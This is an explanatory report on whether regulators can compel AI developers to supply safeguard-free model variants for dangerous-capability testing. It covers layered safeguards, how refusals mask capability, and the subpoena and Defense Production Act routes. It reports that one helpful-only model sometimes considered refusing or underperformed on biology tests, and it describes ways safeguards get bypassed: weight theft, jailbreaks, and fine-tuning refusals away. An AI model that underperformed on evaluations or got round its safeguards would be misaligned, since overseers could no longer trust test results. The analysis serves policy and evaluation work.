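# Whether regulators can compel AI developers to build safeguard-free model variants for testing

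## What a safeguard-free variant is and why testers want one

A safeguard-free variant is a version of an AI model with some or all of its safeguards removed, switched off or never added. Safeguards are everything that stops a model from giving harmful help: the refusals its developer trains into it, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the restrictions on who may have an account and what they may use it for. Developers keep these variants for their own research and lend them to outside testers, including a US government testing centre. So far, the government has had access by agreement with developers. Whether a government can compel access is unsettled, and the answer depends to an unusual degree on how developers build their models.

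Testers want these variants for dangerous capability evaluations, which measure how much a model could help with serious harm such as a biological or cyber attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish, which is separate from whether the model behaves as its developer intended. A model that follows instructions can be dangerous if it is capable enough and the user is malicious.

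### How a model gets its safeguards

A developer first trains a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its general knowledge, including knowledge of chemistry, virology and software flaws that has both good and bad uses. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, and the developer has not yet trained it to refuse requests.

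In the next stage, instruction training, the developer trains the model on examples of requests and good responses, and rewards it for useful answers and completed tasks, until it works as an assistant. Refusal training, often called harmlessness training in the technical literature, teaches the assistant to decline requests for harmful help. It changes how the model responds to requests but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place.

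The remaining safeguards are outside the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes the filters against hacking. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. OpenAI also layers its safeguards, combining trained refusals, system-level filters, and offline detection, which looks for abuse outside the live conversation. Anthropic restricts access as well. It released Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026 but reserved Mythos 5, which has the relevant filters lifted, for a small number of vetted partners.

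A helpful-only model has been pretrained and trained to follow instructions, but not to refuse harmful requests. The table compares it with the public product and with a version that has only its filters turned off.

| Layer | Public product | Filters-off version | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | No |
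| Filters around the model | On | Some or all off | Off only if the developer also switches them off |
| Access | General public | Vetted users or testers | Usually staff and selected testers |

Mythos 5 is a filters-off version with the same weights as Fable 5, so it has the same trained refusals. For its expert biology tests, Anthropic mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of the model instead. An official who demanded "the model without safeguards" could therefore receive either, and would learn different things from each. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists a helpful-only model and the ability to disable filters separately in its scheme of access levels. A tester may well need both, because a filter left running will block answers that a helpful-only model would give.

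### Why a refusal hides capability

When a model refuses to help design a pathogen, the tester learns little about whether it could have helped, because it may give the same refusal whether or not it has the capability. Charnock and colleagues warn that the guardrails on a deployed product can obscure the true ceiling of a model's capability. The concern is a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

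Removing the refusals can also reassure testers that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In July 2026 Anthropic reported on a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which didn't show whether it was able to run one. The helpful-only version remained well below the level that an autonomous operation requires, which is evidence that the model lacked the ability to run one on its own.

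The hidden capability matters because the people a government worries about may get past the safeguards. Someone who steals the weights avoids the filters, which run on the developer's systems, and can train the model further. A jailbreaker words requests to the public product so that they get past its refusals and filters. Where a developer publishes the weights or offers fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples to change a model's behaviour), a customer may weaken the refusals, intentionally or not. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt at theft could have a significant chance of reaching the unsafeguarded biological capabilities of Mythos 5. The company does not currently believe that such states are prioritising the attempt.

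The same system card allows an estimate of how much a test of the public product can miss. Anthropic tested the model on Firefox 147, a version of the web browser with flaws that the next version fixed. It ran five trials on each of 50 categories of crash. In each trial, the model had to write a working exploit, code that turns a flaw into control of the program, in this case enough control to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. With safeguards off, the model succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Anthropic did not score Fable 5, which has the same weights with the filters on, because the filters fired consistently across the hacking evaluations and, on most interfaces, sent the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Fable 5's performance on hacking tasks as "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8% of trials. If so, a tester who had only the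 public product would have recorded about a tenth of the success rate measured with safeguards off.

The 8.8% is inferred for Fable 5 rather than measured, and it depends on how the tester accesses the model. In Anthropic's apps the older model responds instead, but the main programming interface blocks the request by default, so a tester using it could have seen even less. ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, provides more direct evidence of the filters at work. The filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. With safeguards off, the model reached 78% of the markers of progress towards a full exploit, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8.

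OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra presents the same problem. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the version that went on sale in September 2026 blocked the creation of exploits, so a customer could hardly have reproduced the score.

Fable 5's filters have interfered with outside testers' work that was unrelated to weapons or hacking tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, describes evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks. They reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch was recorded in a separate log rather than in the answer, so an evaluator who overlooked the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

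A score without safeguards doesn't show how well the safeguards work. For an ordinary user of Fable 5, the lower score with safeguards is more realistic, and Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 offers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing both scores. This seems right, because the gap between them shows roughly how much protection the safeguards provide, as long as they aren't bypassed.

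Helpful-only models are also imperfect for testing. Anthropic's version showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. The company thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but it did not directly compare that version with the final model. Training a model to be helpful-only may also have side effects. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines whether training a model to answer harmful requests makes it behave badly more broadly, for example by giving harmful answers to innocent questions. A regulator can therefore treat a helpful-only model as good evidence of what the released model could do, but as much weaker evidence of how it will behave.

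### What developers hand over now

In the United States the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after a wider change in federal vocabulary, which Terrill covers in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). Its testing agreements predate the new name. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer deciding whether to trust the centre with a safeguard-free variant therefore has reason to care who else may see the results.

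CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic began in 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the 5 May announcement, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It also states that "developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards" so that national security risks can be evaluated thoroughly.

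In NIST's statement, "frequently" allows for exceptions, and "reduced or removed" could cover anything from one disabled filter to a helpful-only model. NIST does not identify the developers or the models. The statement is still useful evidence in arguments about an order, because it establishes that such variants exist at some companies and that giving them to a government tester is feasible. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

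Testers' reasons for wanting a safeguard-free variant do not give regulators the power to demand one. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the president has authority to mandate the vetting of frontier models, and recommend a short voluntary testing period before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, followed four weeks later and also takes a voluntary approach. It directs agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models", those with the most advanced hacking abilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Its section on frontier models disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order does not mention safeguard-free variants, and a developer could plausibly provide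 the "access" it describes with the filters still on.

The details might settle that point, but they are not public. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, under a classified process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises that process for combining standard-setting with verification. The administration had finalised its voluntary hacking tests by 3 August, Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

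Developers can also face pressure under voluntary arrangements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use early review to impose soft mandates or win concessions from developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer negotiating over test access would presumably have this action in mind.

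### When a developer declines or has no such model

The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part in voluntary testing. A developer that does take part may offer only its public product, or may be willing to help but have no helpful-only model to provide.

The law is likely to treat an order to provide an existing model differently from an order to build a new one. An order to hand over or give access to something that already exists is compelled production, and it resembles a demand for documents or samples. An order to make something new is compelled creation, because the company's engineers must do new work, to the government's specification, on a model the company may not want to exist. Which kind of order a developer faces depends on how it trained its model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* points out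 that developers may train a model for several objectives at once, including refusal, so a distinct pre-refusal version may never have existed. Someone must then develop a helpful-only model specially for the evaluation. Other demands are harder to classify, such as switching off a filter around existing weights, or supplying an old checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in its training) that needs more work before it can be usefully tested.

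Anyone drafting, answering or judging such an order has several decisions to make. The first is whether any law authorises the demand, because if none does, the demand fails before anyone reaches the constitutional question.

1. Establish exactly what the order demands, and whether the developer already has it.
2. Find a law that authorises the demand. The American candidates are agencies' powers to gather information, the All Writs Act (a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their jurisdiction) and the Defense Production Act (a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence). In the European Union the place to look is the AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice. Laws that expressly order companies to build or test something new show what a clear mandate looks like.
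3. In the United States, decide whether an order to build a model is compelled speech, that is, whether it runs into the First Amendment's limits on making people express something.
4. Weigh the developer's costs, and the danger of the variant leaking or falling into the wrong hands, against what the test would reveal.
5. Word the order so that it asks for no more than those answers support.

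## Working out whether the demanded variant already exists

An order for "the model without safeguards" could mean anything from switching off a filter to repeating a large part of the model's training. It helps to settle early which of these an order means, because the objection that the variant does not exist comes up under several of the laws a government might use. Under the Defense Production Act, a developer can argue that a model without safeguards is a new product. The EU's Code of Practice qualifies its mention of helpful-only versions with the words "if it exists".

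The table sorts the likely demands into six levels, roughly by how much work it takes to meet them. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further.

| Rung | Demand | What exists beforehand | Work needed | Who does it | Better described as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch off external filters | The released weights, with filters around them | Changing settings and setting up restricted access | The developer's engineers | Production, usually |
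| 2 | Give access to a helpful-only model that staff already use | The model, ready to run | Opening and securing an account | The developer's engineers | Production |
| 3 | Restore an earlier checkpoint | A saved file, if the developer kept it | Getting it to run on current systems, and possibly more training | The developer's engineers | Production if it runs as saved, creation if it needs training |
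| 4 | Fine-tune the current model so that it stops refusing | The released weights and training tools | Preparing examples, training, checking the result | The developer, or a tester with fine-tuning access | Creation |
| 5 | Fine-tune it towards a specified dangerous subject | The weights and tools, but perhaps not the data | Gathering specialist data, training, expert checking | The developer or a tester, with subject experts | Creation |
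| 6 | Retrain from the base model | The base model and the developer's training data | Repeating the later training without the refusals | The developer | Creation |

A workable distinction is that an order requires production if weights that existed on the day it was issued would satisfy it, and creation if someone must train the model further. This distinction depends on whether the variant is new and is a poor guide to the developer's burden, since running old weights securely might take heavy engineering and a short fine-tuning run much less.

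The easiest case for a regulator is access to a helpful-only model that the developer's staff already use. The developer can raise security objections, but can hardly claim that the model does not exist. It still matters which model the order names. Anthropic did most of its biological and chemical red-teaming of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, on an earlier helpful-only snapshot that it considered representative. An order for "a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1" would cover that snapshot, but an order for "the released model without its refusal training" might describe a model that Anthropic never made.

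### Switching off the filters

The argument for calling this production is that the model stays the same and the developer has often already done it for somebody else. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same one-model arrangement as in June, and invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Customers can therefore use the same weights with fewer filters. Governments have had similar access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research body, tested whether three OpenAI models could break into a realistic company network on their own. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives results with the cyber safeguards disabled. A regulator would say that it is asking for the same access.

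A developer can reply that the existing product is a service that includes the filters, as, for example, Fable 5 includes a probe and a fallback to an older model. A company that had never run its model without the filters would have to build and test a new route through its systems, with separate logging and access controls, and could fairly call that new software.

An existing variant may also have the wrong safeguards relaxed. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, vetted customers could have the life-science safeguards relaxed, while the option to relax the cyber safeguards was to follow "in the near future". The customer version would not yet have satisfied an official who ordered a variant for testing hacking ability, although Anthropic's staff had plainly run the model on hacking tests by then.

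Production still seems the better description, because most of the new work goes into delivery, and a company answering a demand for documents also has to search, copy and redact. The developer's argument is strongest where nobody inside or outside the company has ever run the model unfiltered. That will be rare among developers that publish capability scores, since a score on a task that the public product blocks is good evidence that an unfiltered configuration exists.

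Access to a model without its external filters is much more useful to testers for some models than for others. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received several configurations of OpenAI's model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its tests measures whether a model will help evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. With the external filters off, GPT-6 Astra had refused every request because its trained refusals were still in place, while an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio could measure GPT-6 Astra's ability on this task only because it also had a version without the refusals, which scored 72.8%. A regulator's order to turn off only the external filters would have left the test nearly worthless for GPT-6 Astra but largely workable for GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI released the two models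 about ten weeks apart.

### Restoring an earlier checkpoint

The argument for ordering a developer to produce a checkpoint is that the developer saved it before any official asked for it, so the order would resemble one for an old draft. Developers also run checkpoints for outsiders. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model). METR's observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release.

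That snapshot was recent, however, and the developer was still working on the model. An older checkpoint may depend on software that the company has since replaced. A checkpoint from before the refusal training may also predate much of the instruction training, so it would need further training to be useful. If the developer did both kinds of training at once, a usable version without refusals may never have existed, in which case the developer would have to build one rather than restore it.

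The developer can also object that an old checkpoint is poor evidence about the product on sale, but this affects how much the test would reveal, not whether the checkpoint exists. SecureBio's experience gives the objection some support. After it reported the 2.1% refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the same test, still with the filters off. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a model may change significantly during a pre-release test of 20 business days.

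Regulators should separate demands for production from demands for creation. Handing over a checkpoint and running it as saved is production, even if an engineer must spend time getting old software to work. Any further training is creation, and the order should have separate legal support for it. If the developer has deleted the checkpoint, there is nothing to produce, and recreating it would mean repeating the training. An early request to preserve existing checkpoints would prevent such deletions.

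### Demands that require new training

Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing is creation on any ordinary reading, because the variant does not exist until someone trains it. The demand is somewhat less like creation if the drafter asks for access to a fine-tuning tool, so that the tester does the training. If the developer already sells fine-tuning or runs such a tool internally, this is close to production, because the developer gives access to something it already has and the government makes its own variant. The tool would have to accept harmful examples, though, which a commercial service may screen out.

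Timing also complicates the question. Anthropic used helpful-only versions in testing Mythos 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. An order for the helpful-only version of its next model would therefore cover something that does not exist today but probably will within months, whatever the government does. It is debatable whether the version must exist when the order is issued or only by the date of compliance. A drafter can avoid the issue by requesting access to any such version that the developer makes for its own purposes.

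Fine-tuning a model on a dangerous subject goes further, because it can add ability as well as remove refusals. Regulators have a serious reason to want this, since anyone who obtains the weights could do the same. Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a tester's own data gives a more reliable upper bound on capability, and consider it especially valuable for models that users can modify. However, the developer may have neither the data nor the experts, and complying with the order could leave it with a more dangerous model than any it had before. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the fine-tuning data could aid misuse if it were badly stored or leaked.

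Some specialised models already exist. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a separate life-sciences model that OpenAI offers under "trust-based access". The addendum evaluates beneficial uses such as medicinal chemistry, and does not show that OpenAI has a weapons model. An order to let a tester use the life-sciences model as it stands would be production. But the model has safeguards of its own, and an order to train those away would be creation.

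Retraining from the base model is the most demanding option for the developer, and only the developer has the data and methods to do it. It may also be less useful for answering the regulator's question than a simpler demand, because the retrained model would have somewhat different abilities from the released one. An order for the base model itself requires no new training, since the base model is a checkpoint that the developer can hand over if it kept it.

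### How deep the tester reaches into the model

Charnock and colleagues surveyed current practice and sorted it into tiers, producing the fullest published scheme for describing access. In the black-box tier, the tester sends requests and reads the answers but cannot see the model's internal workings. This tier includes checkpoints, helpful-only models and the ability to disable filters. In the grey-box tier, the tester sees some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its possible next words, and can fine-tune the model on data they choose. The white-box tier gives full access to the internals. It also allows fine-tuning with a custom loss function, which means the tester chooses the mathematical rule used to score and correct the model during training.

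The first three rungs of the ladder therefore fall in the shallowest tier. Fine-tuning by the tester falls in the deeper two, and retraining from the base model does not appear. The paper defines three access levels by combining each tier with an amount of information and time. It describes the middle level, which includes fine-tuning on custom data, as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and cites a 2023 case in which OpenAI allowed it. According to the paper, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models.

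This scheme only partly supports the argument, which a government lawyer might make, that a helpful-only model is a modest request. The tiers rank how much access a tester has to a model, and hence how much of the developer's intellectual property is exposed, but not how much work it takes to make the variant. A helpful-only model that nobody has built yet is therefore in the same black-box tier as one that staff use every day. A model in a shallow tier can also be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack.

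### Finding out what a developer holds

An outsider should begin with the system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. Useful search terms include "helpful-only", "snapshot" and "without harmlessness training". In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic states that a helpful-only version exists and that outside evaluators test versions "with harmlessness training, without it, or both". This is good evidence that Anthropic both has such models and shares them. The evidence for the November release is indirect. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the newer card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the training section, which suggests that the practice continues.

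Anthropic describes its helpful-only version in one place as one that "does not include any safeguards" and in another as having its harmlessness safeguards "removed". Its card for Opus 5.5 refers to a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". These may be loose descriptions of one process, or they may reflect real differences. A lawyer would want to know whether the company left the refusals out, removed them afterwards or only weakened them. The Mythos 5.1 card describes Mythos itself as having "no safeguards", but it also calls Mythos's safeguards "more permissive" and reports that the model refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

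Testers' own reports can be more specific than the system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists AISI and Apollo Research among its outside evaluators, so a reader can look for their publications. The clearest evidence about OpenAI comes from SecureBio, which describes an unreleased "railfree" variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with neither trained refusals nor external filters for biology, and also gives scores for a railfree GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore had such variants of two successive flagship models and let at least one outside body test them. The description covers only biology, so it does not establish that the variant would also answer every request about hacking.

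For other companies the best public source is a survey of what external testers received, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compiled in late 2025. The answers came largely from the companies:

- OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported sharing a "helpful-only" or base model with outside testers. At xAI the longest period of access exceeded five weeks.
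- Google reported nothing deeper than Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters disabled, for between three and five weeks.
- Anthropic had given outsiders pre-release snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the survey does not record whether any was helpful-only.
- For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the survey found no mention of external testing.

The survey treated "helpful-only or base model" as a single category, so a company could have meant either. The difference matters legally because every developer that trained its own model has a base model, unless it has been deleted, but not all of them have made a helpful-only version. The survey also asked what companies had shared, and they may hold more. Google's answer doesn't show whether its staff use a helpful-only Gemini. The evidence is also a year old and concerns a model that Google has since replaced.

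Published reports can confirm that a variant exists much more easily than they can show that it doesn't, so a tester's failure to mention one should also be interpreted cautiously. For example, METR's summary mentions API access and information from Anthropic but does not discuss refusal training. METR was studying whether the model could automate AI research, where refusals probably matter less than in biology. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR signed it off.

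Before drafting a demand, an official should therefore ask the developer which versions of the model it holds, what training each received, who has used them, and which filters it can disable. If the developer says it has no helpful-only version, the official can ask how it obtained any published scores on tasks that the public product refuses.

### How much work a variant takes

There appear to be no published figures for the staff time or computing needed to make a safeguard-free variant. Charnock and colleagues identify staff capacity as one of the two main burdens of wider access, but they give no figures and mostly discuss securing and supervising the tester's access. The ladder therefore orders the demands by the kind of work each involves, and does not show how much more work one takes than the next.

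SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. OpenAI apparently produced a variant with different refusal behaviour in about a week. However, that variant added refusals rather than removing them, and the dates don't show how many people worked on it, how much computing they used or whether they had started before SecureBio reported. The timetable still makes it harder for a large developer to claim that any change to a model's refusals must take months.

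A small developer might truthfully give a very different estimate, particularly if it has never made such a variant. If a company has made one before, its internal records of that work would be far better evidence than any outside guess, but usually only the company has them.

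## What American agencies can obtain with their information-gathering powers

American agencies have no general power to demand things from companies, so an official who wants a particular version of a model needs a statute that authorizes the demand. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a dispute over telephone regulation, the Supreme Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it. A president can issue an executive order telling agencies how to use their powers, but cannot give them powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution supplies.

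No federal statute appears to require developers to submit frontier models for testing. An agency would have to rely on general powers that Congress wrote with records such as account books and price lists in mind, and recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder to use those powers for this purpose.

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. A judge therefore need not defer to an agency that reads "documents" to include a model the company has yet to train. An agency has a stronger position where Congress expressly gave it discretion, for example by letting it demand whatever is "appropriate", but the judge still decides where that discretion ends.

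Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims authority of vast economic and political significance must show "clear congressional authorization", especially if it relies on an old statute that it has never used that way (*West Virginia v. EPA*, 2022). Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that, because of this doctrine and other parts of administrative law, Congress will have to pass new legislation before agencies can regulate frontier models. Their conclusion concerns a licensing scheme that could keep a model off the market. A demand for one existing model in one investigation is far more modest, and a court might well find that it raises no major question. A standing duty on every frontier developer to build and submit test versions would look much more like the claims of authority that the Supreme Court has rejected.

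### Subpoenas and civil investigative demands

An administrative subpoena is a written demand for documents or testimony that an agency issues without first going to a judge. A civil investigative demand is similar but can also require written answers and physical objects. If a company refuses either one, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The court's review is lenient and, under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), requires only that the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Courts can also refuse to enforce a demand that would seriously disrupt the business.

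The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, has broad power to demand material, including "electronic files" and other data "stored in any medium". That wording easily covers a file of weights. The FTC therefore has a plausible claim to a helpful-only model that the developer's staff already use, or to a checkpoint that runs as saved. Its claim to have a developer switch off filters is weaker, because that is a service rather than a file. Awkwardly, this makes a copy of the weights, the most dangerous thing to hand over, easier to demand than supervised access on the developer's own systems. A developer facing a demand for the weights would probably offer supervised access instead, and a sensible agency would accept.

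Relevance is a bigger obstacle. The FTC could argue that it needs a helpful-only model to check a company's public claim that its model lacks some dangerous ability. If the company claims only that its safeguards work, the public product is better evidence. The FTC would also struggle to present how much a model would help a foreign state build a pathogen as a consumer protection matter. Such evaluations are the job of the testing centre at NIST, but it needs developers' agreement to carry them out.

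### Special reports under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The agency can require companies to file reports or "answers in writing to specific questions" about their business, conduct and practices. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, asking among other things how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

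Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission require companies to submit reports and written answers to questions, but not to hand over a model, even one that already exists. It is well suited to finding out which variants a developer holds and how they scored, because the company would have to look up the answers and write them down. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more companies, but few companies build frontier models, so the FTC may not need that approval.

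A special report can require considerable work. In 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington enforced section 6(b) orders that required several hundred large manufacturers to report their finances by line of business, although many did not keep their accounts that way. A government lawyer might cite that case to support an order to run new capability tests and report the scores. That argument seems a stretch, because the manufacturers were rearranging figures about past business, whereas a new test produces facts that nobody has yet. The case would be even weaker support for requiring a company to train a variant for the test.

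### The Defense Production Act's Title VII

Under section 705 in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, the president can obtain information, require reports and inspect the "premises or property" of any person, as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer the Act. The president can also use this power to study whether American industry can support national defence. It is separate from the Act's best-known power, in Title I, which lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work.

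President Biden relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110, of October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Ball and Frazier describe the order as requiring model testing, but it only required companies to provide information, not to give the government a model to test. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have collected the reports every quarter, but never finalised it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether Title VII supported it.

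Ball and Frazier think that using Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to govern AI goes against the marginal role Congress intended for it. They describe the title as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the rest of the Act, and its information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". They also argue that using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act of 1934 to set up a review system would stretch those laws further than courts would be likely to allow.

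The wording of section 705 is wider than their account suggests. A government lawyer could argue that weights are property, that running a model is a way of inspecting it, and that defence planners need to know what American models can do. "Appropriate, in his discretion" is also the kind of express grant that courts must respect under *Loper Bright*. But the government would have to tie the inspection to a real task under the Act, such as a study of AI suppliers' capacity to support the military. General concern for public safety would not be enough. Even then, the argument works only for a model that already exists, because a power to inspect a company's property does not ordinarily include a power to make the company build more.

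The table shows which demands on the ladder each tool could support. These answers are judgments about how a court would probably read the statutes, since no court appears to have ruled on whether any of them covers a safeguard-free variant.

| Tool | What the recipient must do | Switching off filters | Existing helpful-only model or checkpoint | New training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | Produce documents, testify | Doubtful | Possible, if the statute covers electronic files | No |
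| FTC civil investigative demand | Produce files, submit objects, answer questions | Doubtful | Plausible, if relevant to an FTC investigation | No |
| FTC section 6(b) order | File reports and written answers | No | No, only information about it | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Give information and reports, allow inspection | Arguable | Arguable, if tied to the Act's purposes | No clear basis |

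### Producing a record and creating one

The last column rests on a principle that courts have developed mostly in civil lawsuits. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 lets each side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, data and objects in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". A judge deciding whether an agency's subpoena covers an untrained model would probably look to this rule, although it does not directly govern agency demands. In *Alexander v. FBI* (2000), a federal court in Washington held that Rule 34 requires a party only to produce documents that already exist, not to create new ones. By the same reasoning, a developer does not possess a model that nobody has trained.

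Courts make parties work on information they already have. A party may have to convert data into a "reasonably usable form" or compile scattered records into one report. Under a separate rule, Rule 33, it must answer written questions, even if nobody has written the answers down before.

In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios wanted server log data from TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to show which files its users had requested. The operators had not switched on logging, and argued that an order to keep logs would make them create new records. The court disagreed because the data already passed through the servers' memory, and it ordered the operators to preserve the data and produce them with users' internet addresses masked. The decision gives some support to a regulator who wants a developer to switch off a model's filters. Although the model's unfiltered answers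 do not exist until someone runs it, its weights already exist, and the developer would mainly be changing a setting.

A more ambitious lawyer could argue that fine-tuning a model to stop refusing is also conversion, because the knowledge is already in the weights and removing the refusals only makes it readable. However, conversion normally leaves the content unchanged, as when a company exports a database to a spreadsheet. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which are what the tester wants to examine. If a court accepted the lawyer's argument, little would remain of the rule against compelled creation.

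### What courts have ordered AI developers to provide

Copyright lawsuits have produced most of the rulings on what AI developers must disclose. Rights holders in these cases have a problem much like a safety tester's, because a filter that stops a model from reproducing a newspaper article also hides whether the model could reproduce it without the filter. But no court appears to have ordered a developer to provide a model with its filters off.

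The closest ruling comes from the New York case in which newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs show how the model answered without that filter, but they already existed, so the order did not require OpenAI to run anything unfiltered.

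Before handing over the logs, OpenAI had to remove details that would identify users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes the order instructing the parties to agree on a method. OpenAI had earlier resisted producing a sample of 20 million of the tens of billions of logs it keeps, but the district court upheld the orders for that sample on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Removing identifying details from so many conversations takes work, but it is a form of conversion and did not prevent production.

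A regulator could demand existing test records instead of the model itself. Developers that test helpful-only models presumably keep the scores and many of the transcripts, and handing these over would be ordinary document production. It would also be much safer than transferring the model. However, the government could not ask the model its own questions, and it would depend on the developer having kept the records. *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in July, accuses OpenAI of failing to preserve output logs and asks the court to stop the company from relying on a sample of 20 million logs.

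Other cases show how much information a court may require a party to compile. ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* describes an August 2026 order that gave the image generator Midjourney 30 days to deliver a complete metadata report on an entire population of public image jobs, with more than twenty fields of information for each job it produces. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) reports that, in a California case between music publishers and Anthropic, the judge ordered the publishers to disclose how many of their prompts had produced song lyrics and how many had triggered Claude's guardrails or otherwise failed. An agency could ask a developer for similar counts from the developer's own tests, with the safeguards on and off.

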